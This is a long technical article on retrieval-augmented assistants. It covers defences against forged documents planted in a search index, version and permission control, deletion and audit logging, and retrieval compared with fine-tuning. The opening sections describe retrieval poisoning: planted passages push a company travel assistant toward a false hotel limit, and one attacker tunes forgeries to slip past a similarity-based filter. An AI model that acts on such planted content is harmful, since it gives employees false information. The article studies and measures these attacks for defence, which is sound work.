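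Other methods look for the majority without comparing written answers. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) runs a separate, freely available model on the question alone and then on the question with each passage. It measures how each passage shifts the model's internal numbers, subtracts the shift that all the passages share, and discards the passages whose remaining shift is far from the majority's. For ten passages, this takes eleven runs of the separate model and one call to the answering model. The guarantee holds only if most passages are true and the false ones are clearly separated from them in those internal numbers. Quan and colleagues don't claim that every false passage is separated in this way, and a forged policy that differs from the real one only in its dollar figure might not be. *PRA-RAG* (2026) also relies on a majority, but among embeddings of combinations of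 passages, and reports an attack success rate as low as 1% against one known attack.

### When agreement is a warning sign

All these methods treat agreement as evidence of truth, but *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats close agreement as a sign of forgery. Someone who plants several documents to support one false answer tends to produce texts that resemble each other. In 896 of 900 cases examined, the planted passages were closer in meaning to each other than to the honest ones.

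GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-identical copies, and groups the remaining passages by the similarity of their embeddings. For each group of three or more, it calculates

suspicion = relevance × log(*n* + 1) / spread

where relevance is the cosine similarity between the question and the centre of the group, *n* is the number of passages in the group, and spread is their average distance from its centre. It deletes the group with the highest score. This requires no extra calls to the answering model.

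Jiao and colleagues compared the defences on three question sets with GPT-4o. With three planted passages, the attack success rate was 22% to 32% without a defence and 24% to 30% with RobustRAG, so voting hardly helped. ReliabilityRAG reduced it to between 14% and 20%, and GuardRAG to between 0% and 12%. With five planted passages, ReliabilityRAG let 37% to 46% of attacks succeed, compared with 0% to 8% for GuardRAG. Methods that trust the majority have little basis for choosing an answer when half of the ten passages are forged.

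GuardRAG has the opposite weakness. It ignores groups smaller than three, so it can't remove one or two forgeries. The travel assistant may face only one. An attacker who knew the defence and made the forgeries less alike succeeded 23% of the time. Honest documents can also resemble each other. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, accuracy fell from 90% to 72% even with no attack.

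That is a serious drawback in a company, where a policy, a staff handbook and a newsletter may all describe the same rule. In the voting example, seven passages supported $210. RobustRAG would count them as seven votes, while GuardRAG might delete them as a suspicious group. The text alone may not show whether the seven passages came from independent sources or from one person.

### Falling back on what the model knows

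ShieldRAG uses the answers it gets from retrieved passages to search for more evidence. It first discards passages that share unusually few or many words with the question. The model answers from each remaining passage, and software then searches for evidence on each separate answer, excluding the passages that produced those answers. The model filters this new evidence, writes down what it learned about the subject in training, and answers the question using both.

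The table gives Wei and colleagues' results on general-knowledge questions with Llama 3.1 8B. TrustRAG is an earlier method that removes groups of similar passages and compares the rest with the model's own knowledge.

| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Attacks succeeding, 1 forgery | 3 forgeries | 5 forgeries | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79% | 22% | 41% | 64% | 1 |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 15% | 40% | 58% | 11 |
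| TrustRAG | 76% | 3% | 7% | 13% | 3 |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 3% | 5% | 5% | 9 |

ShieldRAG did best but took almost five times as long as ordinary RAG. TrustRAG offers most of the protection and takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

These results are probably weak evidence about private documents, because the model could answer 81% of the questions without any documents. In one case, the question is how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. The only retrieved passages that answer it are forgeries claiming five. The second search finds nothing useful, but ShieldRAG still answers correctly because the model learned in training that there were four. A model would not have learned a company's hotel limit in training, and if it had learned the old limit of $180, that would count against the correct new policy.

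Searching again in the same index also has limited value. With five forgeries per question, the second search returned at least one forgery for 58% of the questions.

### Giving reliable sources more weight

The remaining option is to use information about where a passage came from. Shen and colleagues do this with search rank in a version of ReliabilityRAG for large numbers of passages. It draws two passages at random, has the model answer from them, and repeats this 20 times before looking for the largest set of answers without contradictions. The chance of drawing the passage ranked *i* is proportional to

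0.9^(*i* − 1)

With 50 passages, the top one has about a 10% chance of being picked in each draw and the last about 0.06%. GPT-4o mini answered 77% of the news questions correctly without an attack. With one forgery, its accuracy was 76% if the forgery ranked last, 75% if it ranked 25th and 64% if it ranked first.

Rank is a reasonable guide to reliability on the web because search engine developers have spent decades finding ways to demote manipulated pages. In a company's index, rank may reflect only how closely a passage matches the question, and an attacker writes the forged notice to match closely. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that rank may not be a good guide in company collections and suggest using other information about the documents.

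One such signal is who can edit a document. Shen and colleagues point out that a keyword count could weight each passage by its source instead of counting all passages equally. Suppose the travel policy, which only two people can edit, has a weight of 10 and every other document has a weight of 1. If the policy is among the ten retrieved passages, it outweighs the other nine combined, even if all nine are forged.

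For this to work, the weight has to come from the platform's own record of who added the document. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on ranks or timestamps because attackers can manipulate them. The search also has to return the policy. Ten well-matched forgeries could push it out of the results, so the application should include it automatically for any question about travel rules. The old version of the policy would also have a weight of 10, so if it were still in the index, $180 and $210 would tie.

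## Governing what is retrieved as documents change

The travel assistant can give a wrong hotel limit even if nobody attacks it. The $180 figure was correct until 1 March, and it will keep appearing in answers if the old policy stays in the index. Preventing this is part of governed retrieval, which means controlling which documents enter the index, who may see them and which version applies, and recording what the assistant used.

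### One edit, from file to answer

When the travel office saves the new policy, four things have to happen before every employee gets the new limit:

1. Software detects that the file has changed.
2. It splits the new text into passages and embeds them.
3. It replaces the old passages in the index.
4. The application clears its stored answers. (Many assistants save their answers to common questions and reuse them, which is cheaper than running the model again.)

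| Missed step | What the employee gets |
|---|---|
| Detecting the change | $180, because the index contains only the old policy |
| Embedding the new text | Possibly nothing about directors, because the new text still has the old text's embeddings |
| Replacing the old passages | $180 or $210, depending on which passages the search returns and which the model uses |
| Clearing stored answers | $180 for anyone who asks a stored question, although the index is correct |

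A grounding check would pass every $180 answer in this table.

Amazon Bedrock customers have to start a sync after each change to their documents, according to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*. The sync skips unchanged documents, splits and embeds changed ones again, and removes deleted ones. New text can take a few minutes after the sync to become searchable. For an urgent correction, customers can add, update or delete a document in one step without a sync, according to AWS's *Ingest changes directly into a knowledge base*.

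Microsoft's search service uses timestamps to detect changed files in Azure storage automatically, but it doesn't track deletions by default, according to Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage*. If the travel office overwrites the old policy file, the service updates the passages, but if it uploads a new file and deletes the old one, the old passages stay in the index. In *Does deletion of a document in blob will delete the documents data* (lakshmi, 2024), a customer reported on Microsoft's forum that the assistant kept answering from a deleted document even after the customer had reset and rerun the indexing.

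Microsoft's remedy is to mark a file as deleted, wait for the service to remove its index entries, and only then delete the file. The customer has to set this up before the first indexing run, because it doesn't remove entries for files deleted earlier. Microsoft's guides seem inconsistent on whether it works for documents split into passages. *Define an index projection for parent-child indexing* describes a deletion policy that removes the passages, while the guide to change detection lists a separate deletion request as necessary in such cases. A company can check by deleting a test document and searching for its text.

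### How long an old answer can survive

The longest time that an outdated answer can survive is

time between scans + processing time + time that answers stay stored

With a daily scan, one hour of processing and stored answers kept for six hours, the total is 24 + 1 + 6 = 31 hours.

Suppose the travel office saves the new policy at 0:01 on 1 March, one minute after the midnight scan starts. The next scan starts at midnight on 2 March, and the new passages become searchable at 1:00. At 0:59, an employee asks about the limit. The assistant answers $180 from the old passages, and the application stores that answer until 6:59. Another employee can still receive it almost 31 hours after the edit.

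Clearing the stored answers when the new passages go live would reduce the maximum to 25 hours. Scanning every hour would reduce it to 8, and doing both would reduce it to 2. A failed daily scan adds another 24 hours. The calculation also assumes the six hours start when the assistant writes the answer. If they restart each time the application reuses it, a popular answer may never expire.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants, can either copy files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, or search them there directly. It refreshes the copies every four to six hours, and customers can't trigger a refresh themselves. Microsoft describes direct search as real time, although new files appear only after SharePoint has indexed them. If stored answers are kept for six hours, an old limit could keep appearing in answers for about 12 hours with copying and a little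 over 6 with direct search.

Faster updates can cause the opposite error. If the travel office publishes the new policy in February, an assistant that indexes it immediately may quote $210 before that limit takes effect.

### When both versions reach the model

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model will notice the dates on documents and choose the right version, using facts that had changed on Wikipedia. The team produced 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer, and used 10,000 of them in experiments.

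An ordinary search engine retrieved outdated answers about as often as current ones. Its first five results included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with the outdated answer for 88%. Ranking older documents lower cut the figure for outdated answers to 50%, but it also cut the figure for current answers to 70%.

The researchers then gave each model one current passage and two that were on topic but didn't contain the answer. In a second run, they added one outdated passage. The prompt included today's date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. The table shows the shares of right and wrong answers. In the remaining cases, the model responded that it wasn't sure.

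| Model | Without the outdated passage | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% right, 4% wrong | 81% right, 15% wrong |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% right, 5% wrong | 69% right, 19% wrong |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% right, 4% wrong | 54% right, 20% wrong |

Changing the order of the passages helped some models and hurt others. Putting the newest passage first raised the largest model's accuracy to 88% but lowered Qwen's to 41%. The outdated passages came from earlier versions of the same articles, which Ouyang and colleagues consider a limitation because outdated text on the web is more varied. But this similarity makes the test more relevant to company policies, whose versions also share most of their wording.

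All three models date from 2024. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) provides a newer test, based on 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. It counts how often an outdated document made a model change an answer it had got right without documents. This happened for 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

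That instruction creates a dilemma for RAG developers, who want the model to prefer the company's documents to its own memory. It works well when the documents are current, and models in the same experiments followed such documents 97% to 100% of the time.

A better model may not solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). The prompt may have included the instruction to follow the document, so the 89% isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 37%.

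Another experiment by Ahmed and colleagues suggests that telling models when a document stopped applying can help them give the current answer. They took 50 outdated documents and changed only today's date in the prompt, so that each document was in force in one version and out of date in the other. Dates alone made little difference to the models' answers. When the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when this was stated in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

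"In force until 1 March" is therefore a much more useful label for the old policy than its publication date. But the people who wrote that policy couldn't have known when it would be replaced, so the platform has to add the end date when the new version arrives.

### Recording which version counts

In *Companies can build RAG in days* (Sayyad, 2026), the advice is to decide which document is authoritative, and to know when a newer policy has replaced it, before trying to improve the search. For the travel assistant, the records might look like this:

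| Document | In force from | In force until | How the assistant uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old travel policy ($180) | 1 June last year | 1 March | For questions about stays before 1 March |
| New travel policy ($210) | 1 March | No end date | For current questions |
| Handbook page that repeats the limit | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not for travel rules; it links to the policy |
| Draft published by mistake ($250) | Never | Never | Not at all; investigators can still open it |

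For a question about date *t*, the search admits a passage only if

in force from ≤ *t* < in force until

Here *t* is the date the question is about, which may not be the date it is asked. An employee who claims expenses in March for a February hotel stay needs the $180 limit. If the company had deleted the old policy when the new one arrived, the assistant would either have no answer or wrongly apply $210. The application can use today's date when a question doesn't mention one, but if the answer depends on when the employee travelled, it should ask for that date.

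These dates also let the travel office publish the new policy early. It can sit in the index throughout February without affecting answers about February stays. The filter starts to admit it at midnight on 1 March, without waiting for a scan or processing. The application still has to clear its stored answers then.

Filtering by version works well in tests. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, wrote 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about amended British laws. Ordinary search mixed up the versions. For a question about version 2.0 of PyTorch, a software library, it ranked the 2.0 page last of seven. Organising the index by version and restricting each search to the right version raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points. A plain filter on version labels did almost as well as a detailed map of how the versions were related, scoring 85.5% compared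 with 86.1%.

Filtering isn't enough to answer every question about versions. If an employee asks when directors first had to approve expensive rooms, and the new policy only states the rule, neither version contains the answer. VersionRAG compares each version with the one before it and adds the differences to the index as text. This raised accuracy by another 21 to 36 points on questions about changes that the documents didn't mention.

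The platform also needs to record when one document changes another, because the search may not find both. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes an engineer who asks whether a software flaw is still unpatched. The search finds the original warning, but the note announcing the fix ranks 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents, because it describes a new release and hardly resembles the question. Similarly, a finance memo about the spring budget could raise the hotel limit without looking like a travel policy. If someone links the memo to the policy, the application can fetch both whenever the search returns either.

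All of this depends on accurate dates. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, a ranking method that used dates reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could rank the outdated document higher. Correcting a date at least takes little computation on Amazon's service, where changing only a document's labels usually doesn't require embedding its text again, according to AWS.

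Companies can also test their own systems with questions like those in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), some of which ask about facts that a newer company document has updated. The scoring detects answers that give only the old fact.

### Who may see a passage

The travel assistant's index might also contain directors' travel budgets, which most employees are not allowed to read. The platform can remove these passages before or after the search ranks its results.

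If the system removes the budgets after the search, the search might return ten passages, seven of them from the budgets. The model then gets only three, and the passage with the hotel limit may have ranked eleventh. If the search excludes the budgets from the start, the employee is allowed to read all ten results. Microsoft, which sells this kind of filter, says that filtering during the search is also faster than loading a larger set of results into the application and trimming them there.

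Microsoft's service does this by copying each document's list of permitted users and groups into the index with every passage. When an employee asks a question, the service looks up their identity and groups, and returns only passages whose lists include the employee or one of those groups. If the lookup fails, the service returns an error instead of partial results, which is safer. According to Microsoft, some preview versions before November 2025 could return every document if an application didn't supply the user's identity.

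Copied permissions go out of date just as copied text does. For SharePoint files, Microsoft says its service now detects changes to a file's own permissions on the next run, but not changes that the file inherits from its folder. If someone restricts a folder of directors' budgets that was open to all staff, employees could keep getting answers from the budgets until an administrator requests a resync. For files in Azure Data Lake Storage, another Microsoft service, even a change to one file's permissions has no effect on search until the customer triggers a refresh, according to Microsoft's *Use an ADLS Gen2 indexer to ingest permission metadata*. No scheduled scan corrects the mistake in either case, so the 31-hour calculation does not apply.

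The alternative is to check permissions in the source system when the user asks a question. Copilot Studio stores copies of passages but not of their permissions, and before it answers, it checks there that the user may see the content. Revoking access to a folder then takes effect immediately. But this check comes after the search, so restricted passages can still displace useful ones from the search results.

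A company can combine the two by filtering on the copied permissions and then checking the remaining passages with the source. This would stop employees from using access they have lost. They would still have to wait for the next update to use access they have just gained, which is inconvenient but doesn't expose anything.

Stored answers need the same protection. If a director asks about next year's travel budget and the application stores the answer, an employee who asks the same question could receive it without any search. The application should reuse an answer only for people with the same access, and clear it when that access changes.

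### Deleting a document

Suppose a partner hotel asks the company to delete a brochure because it contains an employee's private phone number. On Microsoft's search service, a background process physically removes deleted entries every few minutes, according to Microsoft's *Update or rebuild an index in Azure AI Search*. If a customer removes a whole data source from an Amazon knowledge base, AWS keeps the embeddings made from its documents if the customer has chosen "Retain" instead of "Delete". The phone number may also survive in stored answers, logs and backups.

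The company can verify the deletion by searching the index for the brochure's identifier. If no passage has that identifier and no other document repeats the number, the assistant can no longer retrieve it.

Removing the number from a model's weights is much harder, because the weights contain no entry for the brochure. Training adjusts a very large number of weights, each of which affects many answers. The most certain method is to train the model again without the brochure, starting from a copy that never learned from it. Editing the existing weights takes less computation but can disturb other knowledge. Testers can check the removal only by asking for the phone number in different ways, and failing to get it doesn't prove that nobody else will.

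Deleting a fact from the index therefore solves the problem only if the model never learned it in training. A company that fine-tunes its model on the brochures would have to deal with both the copy in the index and the one in the model's weights.

### Reconstructing an answer

If an auditor asks in September why the assistant told an employee on 10 March that a room could cost $400, repeating the employee's question won't explain the answer, because the documents have changed since then.

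Even with the same documents, a repeated search may return different passages. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, ran 50 searches repeatedly on a collection of 1,060 documents. Keyword search returned the same documents every time. Embedding search, which used a common shortcut to avoid comparing the question with every passage, gave varying results for 80% of the questions. The researchers measured the overlap between two lists as

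overlap = documents in both lists / documents in either list

The average was 0.61, and the lowest was 0.21. For two lists of ten documents, 0.61 means that they share seven or eight.

The platform therefore has to record the evidence when the assistant answers. A useful record contains:

- the question, the time, and the employee's access rights at that time;
- the identifier and version of every passage in the prompt, in order;
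- the versions of the model and its standing instructions;
- the answer, the results of any checks, and whether the answer came from storage.

The auditor could then find the forged notice, see who added it, and list every other answer that used it. The company could contact the employees who had received the wrong limit, which would be impossible if it had kept only the answers.

The record is only as good as the documents it refers to. If someone can quietly alter an old version, the auditor may read a different text from the one the model read. ContextNest guards against this with a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from a text and that changes if anyone alters the text. For version *i* of a document,

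fingerprint(*i*) = hash(text, author, time, *i*, fingerprint(*i* − 1))

where "hash" is the function that computes the code. Because each fingerprint depends on the previous one, altering an old version breaks the chain from that point on. This reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it. ContextNest also records the state of the whole collection at regular checkpoints, so an investigator can see which versions the assistant could have used on 10 March.

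It is less clear that such a system makes answers more accurate. In a test of 30 questions, with outdated documents mixed in among current ones, 97% of answers passed with ContextNest and 90% to 93% with keyword search, a difference of one or two questions. The first author also works for a software company, PromptOwl. However, ContextNest used only about a third as much input text.

Even a complete record doesn't show why the model gave $400 rather than $210, and it may not be enough to reproduce the answer. In *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* (Pharmaceutical Online, 2026), Ulrich Köllisch, a consultant to drug manufacturers, notes that a language model may give different outputs for the same input. (GxP means the quality rules for making and testing medicines.) He recommends testing such systems statistically, as manufacturers already do for visual inspection, and keeping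 records that link each answer to its sources.

If the model had answered from its weights instead, the company could record which model it used and perhaps what data it was trained on. Those records wouldn't normally identify the document behind the $400 figure or the other answers that document had affected.

Keeping detailed logs can conflict with deleting data. A log that contains the full text of every passage would still hold the hotel employee's phone number after the brochure was deleted. Logging only identifiers and fingerprints avoids this, but once the company deletes the text, a fingerprint can only confirm whether a copy from elsewhere is genuine. The company has to decide how long to keep old versions, because after it deletes one, investigators can't use it to see the text the model was given.

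## Retrieval compared with retraining when facts change

The company could instead train the new hotel limit into the model's weights. The assistant would then answer without searching an index, so no outdated passage could reach its prompt. But the company would have to retrain the model whenever a policy changed, and then check that retraining hadn't damaged other answers.

### What each kind of retraining needs

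Continued pretraining trains the model to predict each next token in additional text, as in its original training. The travel office would supply the new policy, preferably in several wordings.

Supervised fine-tuning uses questions paired with correct answers, so a person or another model would have to turn the policy into examples, such as a question about the hotel limit with "$210" as the answer.

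Either method can adjust all of a model's weights. LoRA, an option that needs less compute, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that this cuts the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Knowledge editing is meant to change one fact at a time. Two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, find the weights most closely tied to a fact and alter only those. The fact has to be expressed as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "hotel limit, is, $210". The rule about directors would need its own edit. Editing also requires access to the weights, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have.

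With retrieval, the travel office replaces the old passages in the index, and the weights stay the same.

### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

Retrieval clearly outperformed continued pretraining in an early comparison, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023). The paper used 910 multiple-choice questions about American events from after the models' training data ended. Mistral-7B answered 48% correctly without help and 88% with retrieval. Continued pretraining on the relevant Wikipedia text raised its score only to 50%, or to 59% when the text included ten paraphrases of each passage. Combining this training with retrieval gave 81% to 83%, compared with 88% for retrieval alone, so the training made the model slightly worse at using documents.

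Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found a further cost. They fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google model, on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar facts. A fact counted as unfamiliar if the model never gave the right answer in repeated attempts. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, it got more of the other questions wrong. The results fit a simple equation:

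accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

where *K* is the number of familiar facts the model has learned from the training set, divided by the size of the set, and *U* is the same for unfamiliar facts. Each unfamiliar fact therefore did about as much harm as a familiar one did good.

When every training fact was unfamiliar, the model correctly answered 96% of test questions about facts it had known well if training stopped early, but only 56% after it had learned the whole training set. Stopping early avoids most of this loss, but only because the model hasn't yet learned most of the new facts, so it doesn't help a company that needs the model to learn the $210 limit.

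A newer training method avoids much of this forgetting. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a small Qwen model 8,000 unfamiliar facts alongside 8,000 familiar ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy on other familiar facts fell from 93% to 78%. They then saved a copy of the model before it learned the new facts, and added a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities moved away from the copy's:

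loss = prediction error + distance from the saved copy's probabilities

This method, self-distillation, reduced the drop from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

Forgetting also depended on how closely the new facts resembled old ones. After the model learned that "Bergadena", an invented city, was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them. Company rules are worded much like one another, so training a model on a new hotel limit might well cause it to make mistakes about meal limits.

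### Half a million changes to Wikidata

Teaching a model a few thousand facts in one session gives little evidence of how it would handle weekly updates. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built WikiBigEdit, a test with 506,035 questions about changes and additions made to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. The changes are split into eight batches, which the researchers applied to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

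ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which stores edited weights separately and chooses between them and the originals when it answers, lasted longer, but its accuracy had returned to its starting level within 10,000 edits. A company that changes 100 documents a month, with several facts in each, could make enough edits in its first month to reach the point where ROME and MEMIT failed.

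Fine-tuning with LoRA worked better than editing for roughly the first 100,000 facts, then got worse. Blending each new set of LoRA matrices with the previous one kept accuracy steadier, and this version did better than plain LoRA after about 100,000 facts. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore a stronger alternative to retrieval than methods designed for editing facts.

Retrieval was the most accurate method overall and at most doubled the time per answer. It answered nearly every question correctly in the original wording, 79% after rephrasing, and 66% when another model had rewritten the question in the voice of a character such as a detective or pirate. These scores probably overstate retrieval's accuracy in practice, because the searchable store contained the question-answer pairs themselves. With a real index, the model has to find the answer within documents.

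Retrieval hardly helped with questions that combined two changed facts. The search found both facts for only 10% of these questions, partly because the questions left out the link between them. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models often failed to combine them. Accuracy on rephrased questions about earlier batches also declined as the store grew, so a larger index can make old facts harder to find even when the model's weights haven't changed.

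### Facts that change more than once

The hotel limit may change again next year, and employees will still ask about earlier stays. Liu, Cao and Li (2026) tested this kind of change in *RAG or Learning?* with 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025. The facts include who was the world's richest person and the dates on which that changed. All the tested models' training data ended before 2024.

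Some questions ask about one date, such as who was the richest person on 20 August 2025. Others ask for everyone who held that title during 2024. A third kind links changes in different subjects, such as a rise in a company's share price and a change in who was richest. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, and each column heading gives the number of questions.

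| Method | Before 2024 (111) | One date (513) | Several dates (218) | Linked subjects (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| ROME | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 25 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| WISE | 47 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 35 | 71 | 4 | 10 |
| Plain retrieval | 11 | 80 | 40 | 17 |
| Retrieval with follow-up searches | 6 | 65 | 47 | 32 |
| Chronos | 50 | 92 | 64 | 61 |

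Fine-tuning came within nine points of plain retrieval on questions about a single date, far closer than in the 2023 comparison, but scored only 4% on questions about several dates. The model had evidently learned many of the facts individually but could not list them together. Retrieval puts the facts together in the prompt, although the search returned only four at a time and many subjects had more than four dated changes.

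A more basic problem with the editing methods was that each edit overwrote the one before. When asked who was the richest person on each of five dates in 2024, the model edited with WISE named Elon Musk every time and was wrong for three of the dates. An edited travel assistant would likewise give $210 for a February stay.

### Why plain retrieval failed on older facts

Plain retrieval cut accuracy on pre-2024 questions from 46% to 11%, but the test design makes this weak evidence against retrieval. The index contained only facts from 2024 and 2025, so the model had no evidence for the older questions. It was also instructed not to answer from memory, since the prompt limited it to the retrieved facts and asked for a bare answer.

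GPT-4o's score also fell, from 61% to 10%, although its weights hadn't changed. The result therefore shows the effect of removing old documents and forbidding the model to answer without them. For private policies, the remedy is to keep old versions in the index, labelled with their dates.

Fine-tuning lowered the pre-2024 score by less, from 46% (51 correct answers) to 35% (39). But this loss came from changes to the model's weights, so adding a document wouldn't reverse it. Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy from 46% to 40% on 817 general questions, most of which are unrelated to recent events.

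### How Chronos uses dates

Chronos, Liu and colleagues' own method, retrieves facts by date as well as by meaning and arranges them on a timeline. It works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the names in the question and the period it asks about.
2. Software searches for each name and favours facts dated close to that period.
3. The model adds relevant older events from memory.
4. The model then either proposes further facts or requests another search.
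5. Software sorts the facts by date, both in one overall timeline and in a separate timeline for each person or thing.
6. The model reads the timelines and answers.

The search ranks each fact by

score = 0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × e^(−*d*/180)

where *d* is the number of days between the fact's date and the period in the question. If the fact's date falls inside that period, *d* is 0.

Suppose an employee asks about a stay on 10 March. The new travel policy dates from 1 March and the old one from 1 June last year, so *d* is 9 days for the new policy and 282 days for the old one. The date terms e^(−*d*/180) are 0.95 and 0.21. If both policies have a similarity of 0.8, the new one scores 0.84 and the old one 0.65, and the search correctly ranks the new one first.

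But the same formula still prefers the new policy for a stay on 15 February. The new policy scores 0.83 because it takes effect 14 days after the stay, while the old one scores 0.66 because it dates from 259 days before. The formula measures closeness in time, not whether a policy is in force. If the search returns both policies, the model can still work out the right one from the timeline. The version filter described earlier would exclude the new policy from the start.

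Compared with plain retrieval, Chronos raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 87% to 96% on single dates and from 25% to 71% on linked subjects. Some of this gain may come from the prompts, because Chronos let the model reason step by step before answering, while the plain retrieval prompt forbade any reasoning in the reply.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of Chronos to see what each contributed. GPT-4o's accuracy on linked subjects fell from 71% to 59% without the date term, and to 51% without the separate timelines. Organising the facts therefore seems to matter at least as much as weighting the search by date.

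Removing the step that adds events from the model's memory cut the pre-2024 score from 64% to 6%. This is further evidence that plain retrieval failed on those questions because it couldn't use facts the model had learned in training. But no retrieved document supports these events, so a grounding check should flag answers that depend on them. Like ShieldRAG, the step can't help with a private travel policy.

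### A result that favours fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. Yang, Song and colleagues built more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia descriptions of 2024 events, which the models' training data didn't cover. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | No update | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
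|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 32% | 65% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to follow instructions | 33% | 39% | 75% | 88% |

Fine-tuning was more accurate in these results, but they may not apply to the travel assistant because the way the researchers made the questions favours fine-tuning. They split the event descriptions into pieces of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words. For each piece, DeepSeek-R1 wrote two questions for training and GPT-4 wrote two for testing. With so little text in each piece, the training and test questions must often have asked about the same facts.

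Fine-tuning also gave the models practice with the test's format. It trained an added component, which could only choose one of the options, on thousands of similar questions. The retrieval setup used a model that had not been fine-tuned and gave it three examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned models may therefore have learned to recognise likely right answers as well as what happened in 2024.

Results on a set of science questions suggest that this practice mattered. Supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on them from about 35% to about 80%, as large a gain as many people would expect from learning new facts. But the questions mostly covered established science that the model could have seen in its original training.

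Training on half the events and testing on the other half would show whether the model had learned the facts or mainly how to answer this kind of question. Accuracy would fall to around 30% in the first case and stay near 81% in the second. Without that test, the result doesn't show that fine-tuning is a better way to teach a model about events.

Yang and colleagues also did not report results for a model with both fine-tuning and retrieval. *Retrievable Gradients* (Su, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes this combination in a comparison using Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives scores out of 100 for two of the paper's nine question sets and the average of all nine.

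| Question set | Untrained model | Fine-tuned | Untrained with retrieval | Fine-tuned with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (short factual answers) | 26 | 29 | 39 | 39 |
| Learned Hands Family (legal classification) | 54 | 84 | 51 | 92 |
| Average of nine sets | 50 | 59 | 51 | 61 |

On average, fine-tuning without documents beat retrieval without fine-tuning, as in the experiment on 2024 events. But the advantage came largely from tasks such as legal classification, where fine-tuning teaches the model what kind of answer to give. On HotpotQA, where the model has to supply facts in its own words, fine-tuning raised the score by only three points, compared with twelve for retrieval.

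The 81% is still far above the 32% that continued pretraining reached on the same events, so turning text into questions may be a much better way to teach facts than giving the model the text alone. A company could have a language model write such questions whenever a policy changes. It would then need to test whether the fine-tuned assistant can state the $210 limit without four options to choose from.

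### Storing documents as changes to the weights

Two methods from 2026 combine retrieval with changes to the model's weights. ReGrad, by Su and colleagues, keeps a searchable index that stores each document's text and its gradient, *g*. The gradient, computed in advance, is the set of weight changes that would make the document's text more probable.

When a question arrives, the search finds the three most relevant documents, and the software temporarily applies their gradients:

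temporary weights = usual weights − step size × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃)

The model answers with the temporary weights, and the software then restores the usual ones. The gradients affect only a small set of LoRA weights.

In tests, applying gradients that only help the model reproduce a text made its answers worse than using no documents. Su and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights and step sizes on question-answer pairs, so that an update computed from a document would make correct answers more likely.

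On Llama 3.1 8B, ReGrad averaged 64 points over the nine question sets, compared with 61 for fine-tuning plus retrieval. Giving the model the documents' text as well raised the average to 67. Continued pretraining improved slightly as the researchers added documents, then got worse between 7,500 and 10,000, while ReGrad kept improving.

Replacing the travel policy would require computing new gradients for its passages and deleting the old ones. The computation takes about 84 milliseconds per document on a single graphics processor, or 70 minutes for 50,000 documents. Storage is the larger burden. Even for a model with 1 billion parameters, each gradient takes a few hundred kilobytes, so 50,000 at 300 kilobytes each would need 15 gigabytes. A company may also have to repeat the preparatory training for its own subject matter. Starting weights trained on general questions lowered a 3-billion-parameter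 model's average score on medical questions from 60 to 45.

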